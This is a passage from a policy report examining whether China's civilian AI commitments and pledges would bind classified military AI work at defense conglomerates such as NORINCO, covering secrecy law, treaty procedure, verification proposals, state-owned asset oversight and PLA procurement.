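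The inspectors can read documents, question staff and stop the use of equipment that might leak, which gives them more access to a weapons institute than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) or MOST normally has. But they check for possible leaks, such as through an internet connection, rather than for how well a model works, so an unreliable model on a well-sealed network could pass.

### A commercial subsidiary with one secret contract

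A company that takes on a secret contract is still subject to civilian rules for its other work. Suppose a listed software company in CETC's group agrees to build a targeting display for the PLA. It needs a secrecy qualification, cleared staff and suitable premises for that work. Its public chatbot still has to follow the CAC's rules, and it still reports its accounts to shareholders.

Secret work is harder to separate from public work when the two businesses share engineers or code. If the company uses the same image recognition module in a traffic camera and the PLA display, the public version does not become secret merely because the PLA bought it, though the PLA's settings, test results and list of targets probably do. An engineer who fixes a bug for the PLA may have to consider whether making the same fix in the traffic camera would reveal anything secret.

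If secret work falls outside the categories that require a formal qualification, the buyer only has to check that the company can do the job and keep it secret. An ordinary AI company that labels images or advises on data might therefore do occasional secret work without becoming a weapons maker.

### Research that becomes secret later

Research can start in the open and become secret when its purpose or results change. For example, Nanchang Hangkong University (2015), an aviation university, set rules for its defense projects from SASTIND, PLA departments and defense companies. A project that arrives with a secrecy level keeps it. One that arrives without a level should in principle stay unclassified, but if it involves state secrets, a university committee assigns a level and consults higher authorities when necessary.

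The university also has an "internal control" category (内控) for projects that may involve secrets but have no official secrecy level. Staff manage these much like secret projects and keep the core material off computers with internet access. Outsiders can therefore lose sight of this work before it is legally a state secret.

Data can also become secret when combined. Under the 2025 rules, an organization must protect combined data that have become precise or extensive enough to harm national security, and ask the central body in charge of the field to decide their classification. For example, a few photographs of ships in harbor may be harmless, but thousands of them, with times, positions and radar signatures, could train a useful recognition model and show foreign analysts what the PLA can identify.

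Papers that the researchers have already published lawfully remain public, but they become less informative as engineers retrain the model on secret data.

### What outsiders can observe

Organizations must review material for secrets before they publish it. Public evidence about Chinese military AI is therefore incomplete, and the most sensitive work is the least likely to appear in it.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
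|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | A buyer, a supplier and sometimes a price | Classified contracts and test results |
| Research papers | Methods, authors and working relationships | Whether a weapon uses the method |
| Patents | A design that the owner was willing to publish | Whether anyone built it |
| Company filings | Customers, sales and large investments | The content of secret contracts |
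| Chip purchases | Possible computing capacity | What the buyer runs on the chips |
| Exhibitions | A physical machine and its advertised functions | Performance against an enemy |

Patents show the selection most clearly. Under a draft revision of China's defense patent regulations, secret inventions of military value go through a separate patent system, and top-secret ones cannot receive even a defense patent. An ordinary published patent, like the one for NORINCO's intelligence model, therefore presumably describes something that neither its owner nor the authorities considered secret. Analysts can reasonably assume that NORINCO knows how to do at least what the patent describes, but not that this is its best system.

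Several kinds of evidence together reveal more than any one alone. If the same institute publishes on ship recognition, buys AI chips and wins a contract for a missile seeker, it is probably working on an AI seeker. But this evidence would not show how often the seeker misidentifies a ferry as a warship, or whether an operator can call off the attack. An outside analyst would need to know both to check a promise about human control.

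Physical access is also getting harder to arrange. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on protection of military-industrial facilities* (2025) describes regulations for sites where companies develop, make, test and store important weapons. The regulations took effect on September 15, 2025, and Xinhua's Chinese-language summary mentions protected zones with controlled entry. A draft that the government published for comment in 2017 listed data centers, test ranges and rooms for designing key technologies among the protected sites.

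### How verification proposals would fare

Most technical proposals for verifying AI agreements deal with large data centers. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six approaches for confidentially overseeing AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The paper also warns that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

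These methods might detect a conglomerate training a large model if the monitors covered its data center. They would detect much less of NORINCO's usual work, because fine-tuning needs few chips and the finished software may run on a single computer inside a vehicle. Counting chips would not show what that computer does when it loses contact with its operator.

Monitoring devices would also need approval under the secrecy system. The State Secrets Law forbids connecting a secret network to a public one, or exchanging information between them, without approved protection. A device that sent reports abroad would need very high-level permission, and the institute would suspect it was being used to spy. The PLA might accept a Chinese-made device that gave only a yes or no answer, but a foreign government would then have to trust the device.

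Whistleblowers would face greater danger at a state-owned defense company than at a civilian AI company. Employees with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad and remain under restrictions for a time after they leave their jobs. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about a hidden weapons program could go to prison. Reporting confidentially to Chinese officials with security clearances would be safer, but it would reassure other countries only if they trusted those officials.

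The law does not rule out foreign inspection altogether. Article 37 allows organizations to give state secrets to foreign bodies under national rules, so China's leaders could approve limited visits as part of an agreement. Inspectors might confirm in a test that a vehicle did not fire without an operator's approval, while covers hid its sensors and armor. But engineers could restore automatic firing with a software update after the inspectors left.

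A digital fingerprint, called a hash, could help with that problem. It is a short code calculated from the software file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. Inspectors could record the hash of the version they tested and later compare it with the hash from a vehicle in service, without reading the software. They would need to choose the vehicles themselves and be sure that the hash came from the software the vehicle was actually running.

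## What counts as a Chinese AI commitment and whom it obliges

Foreign inspectors could check whether a NORINCO vehicle waits for an operator's approval only if China had first promised that it does. A commitment here means any public promise to do or not do something in AI, whether it is a political statement, a company's pledge or a binding agreement. China's main AI commitments since 2023 are statements and pledges, and no treaty that specifically limits its military AI is publicly known.

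| Commitment | Who spoke or signed | Whom it obliges | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi Jinping | No one in particular; it makes suggestions to all countries | Calls for prudence |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | A vice minister of science and technology | China as a state, politically | Not mentioned |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Zhipu AI, for itself | The companies that signed | Not mentioned |
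| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Xi | China as a state, politically | Human control of nuclear use |
| AI Industry Alliance pledge, December 2024 | 17 companies, for themselves | The companies that signed | Not mentioned |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Xi | The two governments, to hold talks | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Xi | The two governments, politically | Only in the US account |

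### Statements through civilian agencies

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) represented China at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui led the delegation, according to CGTN's *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023). He spoke at the opening session, as Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that he also attended the government leaders' closed meetings on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged his attendance at the time.

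The Australian Government lists 28 countries and the European Union as signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration names countries rather than ministries, so the commitment is China's, even though an official from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) represented China.

The governments made modest commitments in the declaration. They affirmed that it was "especially urgent" to understand and act on the risks of advanced AI, as quoted in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an online forum post about the text, and they agreed to cooperate on research and policy. The declaration gives developers of the most capable models a particular responsibility for safety, but it requires no tests or reports and sets no deadlines.

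It does not mention weapons or armed forces. Its definition of frontier AI includes some narrow systems that could cause harm, but only if they match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a small network for recognizing tanks would not qualify.

The Global AI Governance Initiative carries the name of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which may overstate the agency's role. Digital Policy Alert records that the CAC published the text on October 18, 2023. Xi Jinping had announced the initiative that morning at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows that China's ambassador then sent it to the UN Secretary-General. Xi also chairs the Central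 Military Commission (CMC), which gives him authority over weapons programs that the CAC lacks.

Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions military AI. It calls on all countries, especially major ones, to adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using military AI. It also calls on research and development organizations, which in any ordinary sense include NORINCO's institutes, to ensure that AI "always remains under human control."

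But these are all suggestions, and the initiative does not define "prudent" or "human control." A commander could call it prudent to field a vehicle that fires on its own if it had passed its trials. The CAC has tried to give the text some practical effect. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, proposed using the initiative as a guiding framework for technical standards. That could eventually affect weapons developers, who must follow national standards that meet military needs.

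Military officials use similar language. In a November 2023 China Daily report, an official named Wu, probably the defense ministry spokesman Wu Qian, repeated the initiative's sentence on military AI. In March 2026 another ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, said that military AI should be human-led and warned against leaving life-and-death judgments to algorithms. He was responding to reports about the US military, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026). His remarks show what the Chinese military is willing to criticize in others, but he did not name any weapon that the PLA itself would give up.

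China has also taken part in talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that these talks began in 2014 and have produced nothing legally binding, partly because they work by consensus. They also argue that a state has to show that human control of a system is credible and has a real effect, not just declare it, because in many such systems the human only gives a formal approval. None of the Chinese statements above includes a way to show this.

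### Company pledges

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced voluntary commitments by AI companies. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). The companies promised to define which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. MLex (2025) reported that the British government's updated list in February 2025 had significantly more Chinese companies, including MiniMax. None of the five defense conglomerates is known to be on it.

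China's AI Industry Alliance released its own pledge in December 2024. The text and the first 17 signatories appear in China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The companies promised to:

- appoint someone responsible for AI safety and set up specialized teams;
- test models before releasing or updating them;
- protect training data and users' data;
- look for security weaknesses in the hardware and software that run their models;
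- explain what their models can do and where their limits are;
- study the risks of newer uses, such as AI agents and robots.

Singer found the Chinese pledge close to the Seoul text and in places identical. The largest difference is that the Seoul companies promised to set limits beyond which they would stop, while the Chinese pledge calls for "realistic safety risk baselines" and doesn't require a company to abandon a model.

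None of the 17 companies is one of the five conglomerates or a known subsidiary of one. Hikvision, which sells its own large models, and Taiji Computer are not on the list. Either could have joined later, since the list covers only the first signatories.

The defense conglomerates probably did not sign because the alliance wrote the pledge for companies that develop large models and offer them to customers, which is not the conglomerates' main business. State ownership does not explain their absence, since China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary both signed, and SASAC oversees their parent groups just as it oversees NORINCO.

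Several companies that did sign are still important to military AI. DeepSeek's models are in NORINCO's P60 vehicle, and Zhipu's ChatGLM is the basis of NORINCO's patented intelligence model. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's pledges apply to their own conduct. The Chinese text includes a commitment to "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives," which could lead a developer to test a model more carefully before publishing it, but it does not bind an institute that later downloads the model and trains it further. NORINCO's academy applied for its patent in late 2024, some months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but using ChatGLM did not bind the academy to any of Zhipu's promises.

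The speech recognition company iFlytek signed the December 2024 pledge, and iFlytek Digital, which shares its brand, won more contracts than any other nontraditional vendor in CSET's data on PLA procurement. The pledge does not exempt military customers, so its wording implies that iFlytek should test a model before releasing it to the PLA, as it would for a hospital. However, the pledge singles out only industry, education, healthcare, finance and law for testing, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

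The pledge could still lead to binding rules. MIIT guides the alliance, and Singer notes that the alliance's proposals from 2019 and 2020 became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules came from the CAC and concern services to internet users, so they are a weaker precedent for rules on weapons. MIIT also houses SASTIND, but the pledge is not a SASTIND requirement.

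### The leaders' talks in 2024 and 2026

Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and China's summary included the same point. Singer describes this as the only real result of US-China coordination on frontier AI until then.

The statement covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A command system that could order a launch by itself would conflict with it, which might concern CETC, since it builds command systems. The statement would not prevent CASC from using AI to steer a missile after a person has ordered the launch, and it does not apply to NORINCO's armed vehicle. The two leaders also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI in general, but that wording has the same weakness as the 2023 initiative's.

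High-level talks resumed in 2026. On September 20, a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that it also covered AI. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

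ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical accounts from the two governments, both describing an exchange of views on "risks and benefits." Neither account's passage on AI names the agency that will lead the dialogue, defines an incident or mentions weapons. An incident channel could help if a Chinese military drone malfunctioned near an American ship, but only if the Chinese official who answered could get information from the PLA.

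The Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence", while China calls it artificial intelligence. China's foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording and that countries could discuss the matter further. The difference does little harm in a statement about holding talks, but it would cause trouble in an agreement that limited particular systems, because a program that identifies tanks in camera images is AI but not superintelligence.

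Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and their governments gave different accounts of what the two leaders said about AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

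Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would require a person to take part each time NORINCO's vehicle chose a target. The second would allow the vehicle to choose all its targets without human help once a general had ordered an attack.

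Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting supports neither version. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. This statement is part of Xi's own remarks and not one of the joint results listed later, which consist of an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua does not mention military decisions, and the four Chinese officials it names as present, Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming, are all civilians.

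The most cautious reading is that Xi endorsed human control of AI in general, and Bessent either applied this to weapons himself or described a part of the conversation that China chose not to publish. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Xi's statement has more authority within China than a vice minister's because he leads the Party, the state and the CMC. He could turn it into an order for the military, but nothing published so far shows that he has.

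### What a ministry may sign

None of these commitments is a treaty. China's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (缔结条约程序法) applies to treaties, agreements and other documents of the same nature, whatever their title. It lets China conclude them in any of three names.

| Name on the agreement | Who decides to negotiate and sign | Who signs the negotiator's authorization |
|---|---|---|
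| People's Republic of China | State Council | Premier or foreign minister |
| Government of the People's Republic of China | State Council | Premier or foreign minister |
| A government department | The department, for matters within its own powers | Head of the department |

Article 5 lets a department sign an agreement on its own business, either on its own decision or after consulting the foreign ministry. MOST could therefore agree with a foreign science ministry to exchange researchers or compare methods for testing civilian models. If the agreement involves a major question or the powers of another State Council department, MOST must send it to the State Council for a decision.

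If MOST wanted to promise that every Chinese laboratory would report dangerous AI experiments to a joint office, the promise would cover NORINCO's institutes, which SASTIND regulates and SASAC owns. MOST could propose the promise and draft the text, but only the State Council could decide to sign it.

The rules are harder to apply to a promise about the PLA's weapons. Article 5 refers to other departments "under the State Council," and the CMC is not one of them. The treaty procedure law does not mention the CMC. Such a promise would surely count as a major question, so MOST would still have to go to the State Council, but the State Council does not command the PLA either.

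Rules that the State Council issued in 2022 partly fill this gap. They took effect on January 1, 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties* (2022). The rules require officials to report treaties that involve vital national interests, including security, to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them. The Party leadership could then make sure that the CMC accepted the terms. Officials would almost certainly have to report a treaty on military AI.

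Some treaties also need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Under Article 7, these include political treaties and agreements that differ from Chinese law. The requirements are lightest for departmental agreements, which the department only has to register with the foreign ministry.

The Bletchley Declaration's wording and common practice both suggest that it is a political statement. If so, it did not have to go through the steps in the treaty procedure law, though officials presumably cleared it internally before Wu traveled. China could therefore endorse it without the State Council having to decide under that law whether the defense industry would comply, which is a reason not to read much into the endorsement.

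### Responsibility under international law

Under international law, treaty obligations fall on the state, however it divides the work of carrying them out internally. The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which China joined in 1997. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

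Article 26 requires each party to carry out its treaties in good faith. Article 27 bars a state from using its internal law to justify breaking them. China therefore could not defend a broken treaty by arguing that the State Council had signed it and the CMC was a separate body.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out related rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or position in the government. The PLA, the CMC and MOST are all state organs.

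It is less clear when the conglomerates' conduct counts as China's, because they are separate companies. It does if they are using governmental authority given to them by law, or if the state directs or controls the particular conduct. State ownership alone is not enough. The companies' separate status would seldom help China in a dispute over weapons, because the PLA orders the weapons and puts them into service. It could matter for a promise about research. If a NORINCO institute trained a model prohibited by a treaty on its own initiative, China's liability might depend on whether the treaty required China to prevent companies from doing so.

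Article 46 of the convention limits the rule against pleading internal law by letting a state escape a treaty if its consent clearly violated a fundamental internal rule on who may conclude treaties. Courts have interpreted this exception narrowly. In 2002 the International Court of Justice rejected Nigeria's argument that a 1975 declaration signed by its head of state was invalid because the country's Supreme Military Council had not approved it. The court held that other countries have no general duty to keep track of a state's constitutional rules, and that a head of state can normally bind the country.

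A vice minister has no such presumed authority. Under Articles 7 and 8, an official below the level of foreign minister usually needs either formal authorization or circumstances showing that the states involved meant to do without it. An agreement signed without either has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. A country that accepted MOST's signature alone on a promise about Chinese missiles would therefore take a considerable risk. China's foreign ministry publishes the treaty procedure law in English, so the other country could easily check its requirements.

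A document can bind a state even if it is not called a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because the text listed specific undertakings, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never intended to make one. A government can also bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the court found that France had done so by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

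Under these cases, a Chinese leader's words could conceivably become law, but only if they showed an intention to be bound. Xi's statement in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure human control is too general to show that. The foreign ministry also did not use the word "agreement" in the title of its list of results from the September visit, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

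### An agreement that nobody passes on to NORINCO

Suppose China and another country agree not to deploy armed ground vehicles that can fire without a person's confirmation. Officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) lead the early talks because the subject first came up in a dialogue on AI safety. The State Council approves the Chinese draft, the Party leadership does not object, and the foreign minister signs in the name of the government. After any necessary ratification, the agreement enters into force on January 1.

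NORINCO's contract, by then two years old, requires the vehicle to keep firing on its own if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Nobody at the CMC changes the requirement, and neither SASTIND nor the PLA's equipment department writes to the institute. The vehicle passes its tests in the spring. In June a military representative accepts it, and a PLA brigade puts it into service.

China has now broken the agreement, because the brigade is an organ of the state. The institute has not disobeyed anyone, since its license is valid and it has delivered what the PLA ordered. If it had removed the automatic firing function, the PLA could have refused the vehicle. The engineers may never have heard of the agreement, and even if they had, they would have had no authority to change a military requirement.

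The other country could demand that China withdraw the vehicles or disable the function, and China could not refuse on the grounds that MOST had no power over NORINCO. If the two countries had made the same promise in a political declaration, the other country could complain and perhaps stop cooperating, but it would have no legal claim.

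## Whether a civilian commitment would reach classified programs

The PLA brigade in that example received a prohibited vehicle because nobody with authority over the program acted on the agreement. A skeptic could make the same case against any AI commitment that China makes through a civilian agency:

1. The CAC and MOST can give orders only on matters within their legal powers.
2. Classified weapons work is outside those powers.
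3. No other authority would apply the commitment to that work.

If all three premises are true, the commitment does not reach classified programs. The statutes largely settle the first two. Most of the disagreement is about the third, which is a prediction about what Party leaders, regulators and commanders would do.

The argument is strongest against a political statement by one agency, since a treaty in China's name would already have gone through the State Council. If a vice minister from MOST declared abroad that Chinese AI systems will not attack a target until a person confirms it, NORINCO's armed vehicle would violate that promise, because it keeps firing when jamming cuts off its operator.

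### What the two agencies can order

China's Legislation Law lets a ministry make rules only within its own powers. If a subject involves the powers of several departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue rules jointly. The Central Military Commission (CMC) makes the military's regulations. The first premise is therefore correct when the CAC or MOST acts alone.

Joint rules can go further, because each agency that signs adds its own powers. In April 2018 MOST and SASAC issued joint opinions on innovation to all central companies, including the defense conglomerates. SASAC owns these companies, so it has a shareholder's authority over NORINCO that MOST lacks. The opinions encourage innovation through policy guidance, research spending and training, and ask each company to carry them out in light of its own situation. They are a good precedent for how MOST could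 address the conglomerates directly, but a poor one for a prohibition.

AI policy now works in a similar way. MIIT issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) jointly with SASAC, the market regulator, the data administration, the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and other bodies. The document covers AI in industry, so it gives the conglomerates a reason to put more AI into their factories.

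The CAC and MOST also have ties to Party bodies that rank above them. The CAC also serves as the office of the cyberspace commission, and since 2023 MOST has housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Party commissions can deal with both the State Council and the military. When the cyberspace commission began in 2014 as a "leading group," its members included Fan Changlong, then a vice chairman of the CMC. The CAC could therefore send a proposal on military AI to the commission, which could issue it as a Party decision.

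However, an office that prepares a commission's papers does not make its decisions. The CAC's name on an international statement is not evidence that the commission has ever discussed weapons. Under both the joint rules and the commissions, the power over NORINCO would come from a body other than the civilian agency, so the skeptic's argument depends even more on the third premise.

### Civilian rules inside defense companies

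The second premise is too broad. Ethics review can cover secret weapons research, although the institute and its own overseer would decide the outcome. A more accurate premise is that the CAC and MOST can't decide how a classified weapon behaves, even though some of their rules apply to the people who build it.

A civilian commitment could also reach classified programs through mixed companies, such as the CETC subsidiary that uses one image recognition module in both its traffic cameras and its PLA display. If the CAC persuaded developers to test such software against deliberately altered images, the subsidiary would test the module for its city customers, and the PLA would get the improved version too, even though no one had applied the commitment to the classified display.

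This kind of spillover works for general qualities, such as resistance to tampering. It does little for limits on use, because a civilian product such as a traffic camera controls no weapons and so doesn't need limits on using them. It also weakens once engineers maintain a separate military version.

A pledge in the subsidiary's own name could do more, because it would cover the whole company, including its secret contracts, unless the text limited it to certain products. The managers would then have to tell the PLA about any conflict between the pledge and a contract. But they could hardly explain a refusal to the public, and the PLA could give the work to a company that had made no such pledge.

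### A decision by the Party leadership

Because the Party has authority over both the government and the armed forces, only its leadership could apply a civilian promise everywhere at once. It has used this power to impose a restriction that many officers disliked. In July 1998 Jiang Zemin, who then headed both the Party and the CMC, ordered the PLA to give up its commercial businesses. Within months, military and civilian officials had closed thousands of companies or transferred them out of PLA control. But military units kept renting out property and selling services such as hospital care. In 2016 the CMC ordered them to end paid services within about three years.

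Jiang's order worked, but completing it took a second order 18 years later. Auditors can also find a hotel or a lease much more easily than a setting that lets a vehicle fire without its operator. To be effective, a Party decision on AI would need technical inspectors, most of whom work for the PLA or the companies.

Getting the leaders' attention is probably the bigger obstacle. They have little reason to take up a vice minister's statement at a foreign conference unless another government keeps raising it or an accident makes it urgent. If they did act, they could keep the decision secret and later reverse it secretly, so the other government might not know whether the commitment still applied.

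### An order from SASTIND

SASTIND, the defense industry regulator, could add an AI condition to the licenses and project approvals it already controls. It also meets other space agencies under the name China National Space Administration, and works with the International Atomic Energy Agency under the name China Atomic Energy Authority. This gives it an unusual advantage, because it can take part in an international discussion and then regulate the companies affected.

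Space debris is the closest precedent. China's space agency joined an international committee on debris in 1995. In 2002 the committee agreed on voluntary guidelines, which include draining leftover fuel from used rocket stages so they do not explode. SASTIND later issued its own debris rules, which took effect in 2010 and apply to Chinese space launches. Because CASC builds most of China's launch vehicles, voluntary technical guidelines became a domestic requirement for a defense conglomerate.

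The same guidelines discourage deliberately destroying satellites when the fragments would stay in orbit for a long time. But on January 11, 2007, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile at an altitude of about 850 kilometers, leaving more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. The space agency's membership of the committee did not stop the military from carrying out the test.

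This history suggests that SASTIND can pass a technical limit on to the companies when the military has no strong objection, but is much less likely to impose one on a weapon that the PLA wants. Its nuclear energy work is similarly limited, since China's safeguards agreement lets international inspectors visit only civilian facilities that China itself offers. No SASTIND order limiting what AI may do in a weapon is publicly known.

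### SASAC's targets and AI program

SASAC's power comes from state ownership. Article 4 of the State Council's regulation on state-owned assets, first issued in 2003, describes a system that combines control of assets, personnel and business matters. Article 5 makes the State Council the owner's representative for large companies important to national security, and SASAC performs that role for the five conglomerates.

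SASAC's compliance measures for central companies are more directly linked to international promises. Article 3 defines compliance as following Chinese laws, regulatory requirements, industry standards, "international treaties and rules" (国际条约、规则), and the company's own rules. Article 4 lets SASAC assess each company's compliance system and hold it accountable for violations. Under Article 5, compliance covers every department, every stage of the business and all staff.

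In the example of the agreement that nobody passed on, these measures would have given a NORINCO compliance officer grounds to question the vehicle. But the PLA contract would still have required automatic firing, and Articles 3 to 5 do not specify whether the contract takes priority. A vice minister's statement would give the officer weaker grounds than a treaty. An official could call the statement one of the "rules" in Article 3, but a company that preferred to ignore it could reasonably disagree.

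SASAC can also put a commitment into the company leaders' annual targets. China Daily reported in March 2026 that SASAC had tailored 76 percent of its annual performance indicators to individual companies. It could therefore give NORINCO a target on human control of weapons without giving one to a telephone company.

Profit remains an important part of the assessment. In the magazine *Finance World* in 2019, Chen Ao and Quan Yongchao described revised measures, effective that April, that replaced total profit with net profit as an indicator. A company's financial targets were placed in the top tier if they aimed for growth of at least 7 percent or the company's best result ever. A NORINCO executive who lost a vehicle order by insisting on human confirmation would have to make up the profit elsewhere.

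SASAC could deal with that problem through the assessment measures it issued in 2016. Under these measures, which *央企负责人将面临分类考核* describes, SASAC lists special tasks for each company, including work that protects national security, and takes them into account if they have a major effect on the year's results. It could treat the lost order the same way. But the allowance exists mainly so that companies can serve the state's strategic aims without getting a poor grade, and the PLA's order for the vehicle would fit that purpose at least as well.

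SASAC currently uses this influence to promote AI through its "AI+" program for central companies. In August 2025, it released a first list of 40 high-value uses of AI, according to Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025). At a press conference in January 2026, Vice Chairman Pang Xiaogang presented central companies as major drivers of AI across industry, according to Zhong's *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (2026).

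*AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026) reports that SASAC clarified the program's aims at a meeting in February 2026, telling the companies to achieve breakthroughs in large language models, turn research samples into products, spend more on computing power and find uses for AI that suit their main business. Weapons are the main business of the five conglomerates. *Central SOEs urged to ramp up digital efforts* (Ren, 2026) reports that by May, SASAC was again urging central companies to carry out the program in depth.

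All of these goals push the companies to build and use more AI. In Ren's account of the February meeting, the closest thing to a safety requirement is that SASAC wanted uses with "high adaptability and reliability," so that companies could introduce them on a large scale. SASAC could build on that phrase by, for example, asking for test results before a company counts an AI project toward its targets. But it would have trouble checking the results for a secret weapon, because the PLA controls access to them.

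The program is nevertheless evidence that a civilian body can set an AI agenda for all the central companies and revisit it every few months. No law prevents that body from adding a restriction to the agenda.

### PLA contract terms

As the buyer, the PLA could apply the commitment most precisely, through its specifications and tests. It can also punish a supplier by excluding it from future contracts, as it did in 2026 to Shanxi 100 Trust, the seller of DeepSeek systems. The Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch* (2025) reports that the PLA also barred four Chinese universities from its procurement.

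Exclusion is a credible threat against a university or a small software company, since others can do the same work. It is far less credible against CASC, which the PLA needs for its missiles and satellites. The PLA could still reject one product, withhold a payment or demand a new project manager, and those penalties are probably enough for a software defect.

The PLA's demand for autonomous weapons is the weak point of a civilian commitment. A promise by the Ministry of Science and Technology does not bind the Central Military Commission's equipment buyers, and a commander who expects heavy jamming has a military reason to want a vehicle that can fight without its operator. Unless the Commission adopts the promise, a contract for such a vehicle is more likely to require automatic firing than to forbid it.

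Even if the PLA were willing to apply the commitment, changing its contract template would not be enough. Vehicles already in service would need a software change, and every unit would have to install it. The PLA would also have to decide whether the commitment covered prototypes, exercises and weapons for export, because a short political statement is unlikely to mention them.

### Limits on civilian suppliers

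The civilian agencies have power over the companies that develop the models and buy the chips. Since the conglomerates rely on civilian models, the CAC could try to influence weapons work indirectly, by restricting what DeepSeek or Alibaba may release or whom they may serve. Unlike the other routes, this one requires no cooperation from the PLA or the defense regulator.

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The purpose was apparently to favor Chinese chips rather than to make AI safer, but the instruction shows that the CAC can affect what hardware the leading civilian developers use.

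Open-weight models greatly weaken control over suppliers, because DeepSeek can cut off a NORINCO engineer who uses its online service but not one who runs a downloaded copy. At one byte each, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's R1 take up about 671 gigabytes. They fit on one ordinary hard drive and download in about an hour and a half at one gigabit per second. Ren reports that cumulative downloads of Chinese open models have passed 10 billion. Even if many of these are repeats by automated systems, no agency could recall all the copies.

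License terms have not reliably kept civilian models out of military use. Meta's license for its Llama 2 model prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used a Llama model to build a military tool called ChatBIT. DeepSeek's license for the first release of its V3 model, in December 2024, also prohibited military use. A month later the company released R1 under a standard license with no such condition.

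If the CAC told DeepSeek to keep its next model closed, NORINCO could continue using the current one or switch to a foreign open model. The restriction would matter more if newer models were much better at the task.

Chips are easier to control because each one can be in only one place at a time. A limit on sales to defense companies would still do little to restrict finished weapons, which need few chips. It would also conflict with China's effort to replace foreign chips in its armed forces. McFaul and colleagues describe the use of civilian AI as a deliberate part of Beijing's military modernization, so a civilian agency that tried to cut off the supply would work against national policy.

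### The 2019 pricing reform

All these routes except supplier limits depend on the conglomerates doing what the center wants. The best recent test of whether they do involves weapons pricing. For years the PLA usually paid the sole supplier of a major weapon its costs plus 5 percent. A company that spent 100 million yuan on a radar earned 5 million in profit, but if it let the cost rise to 120 million, it earned 6 million.

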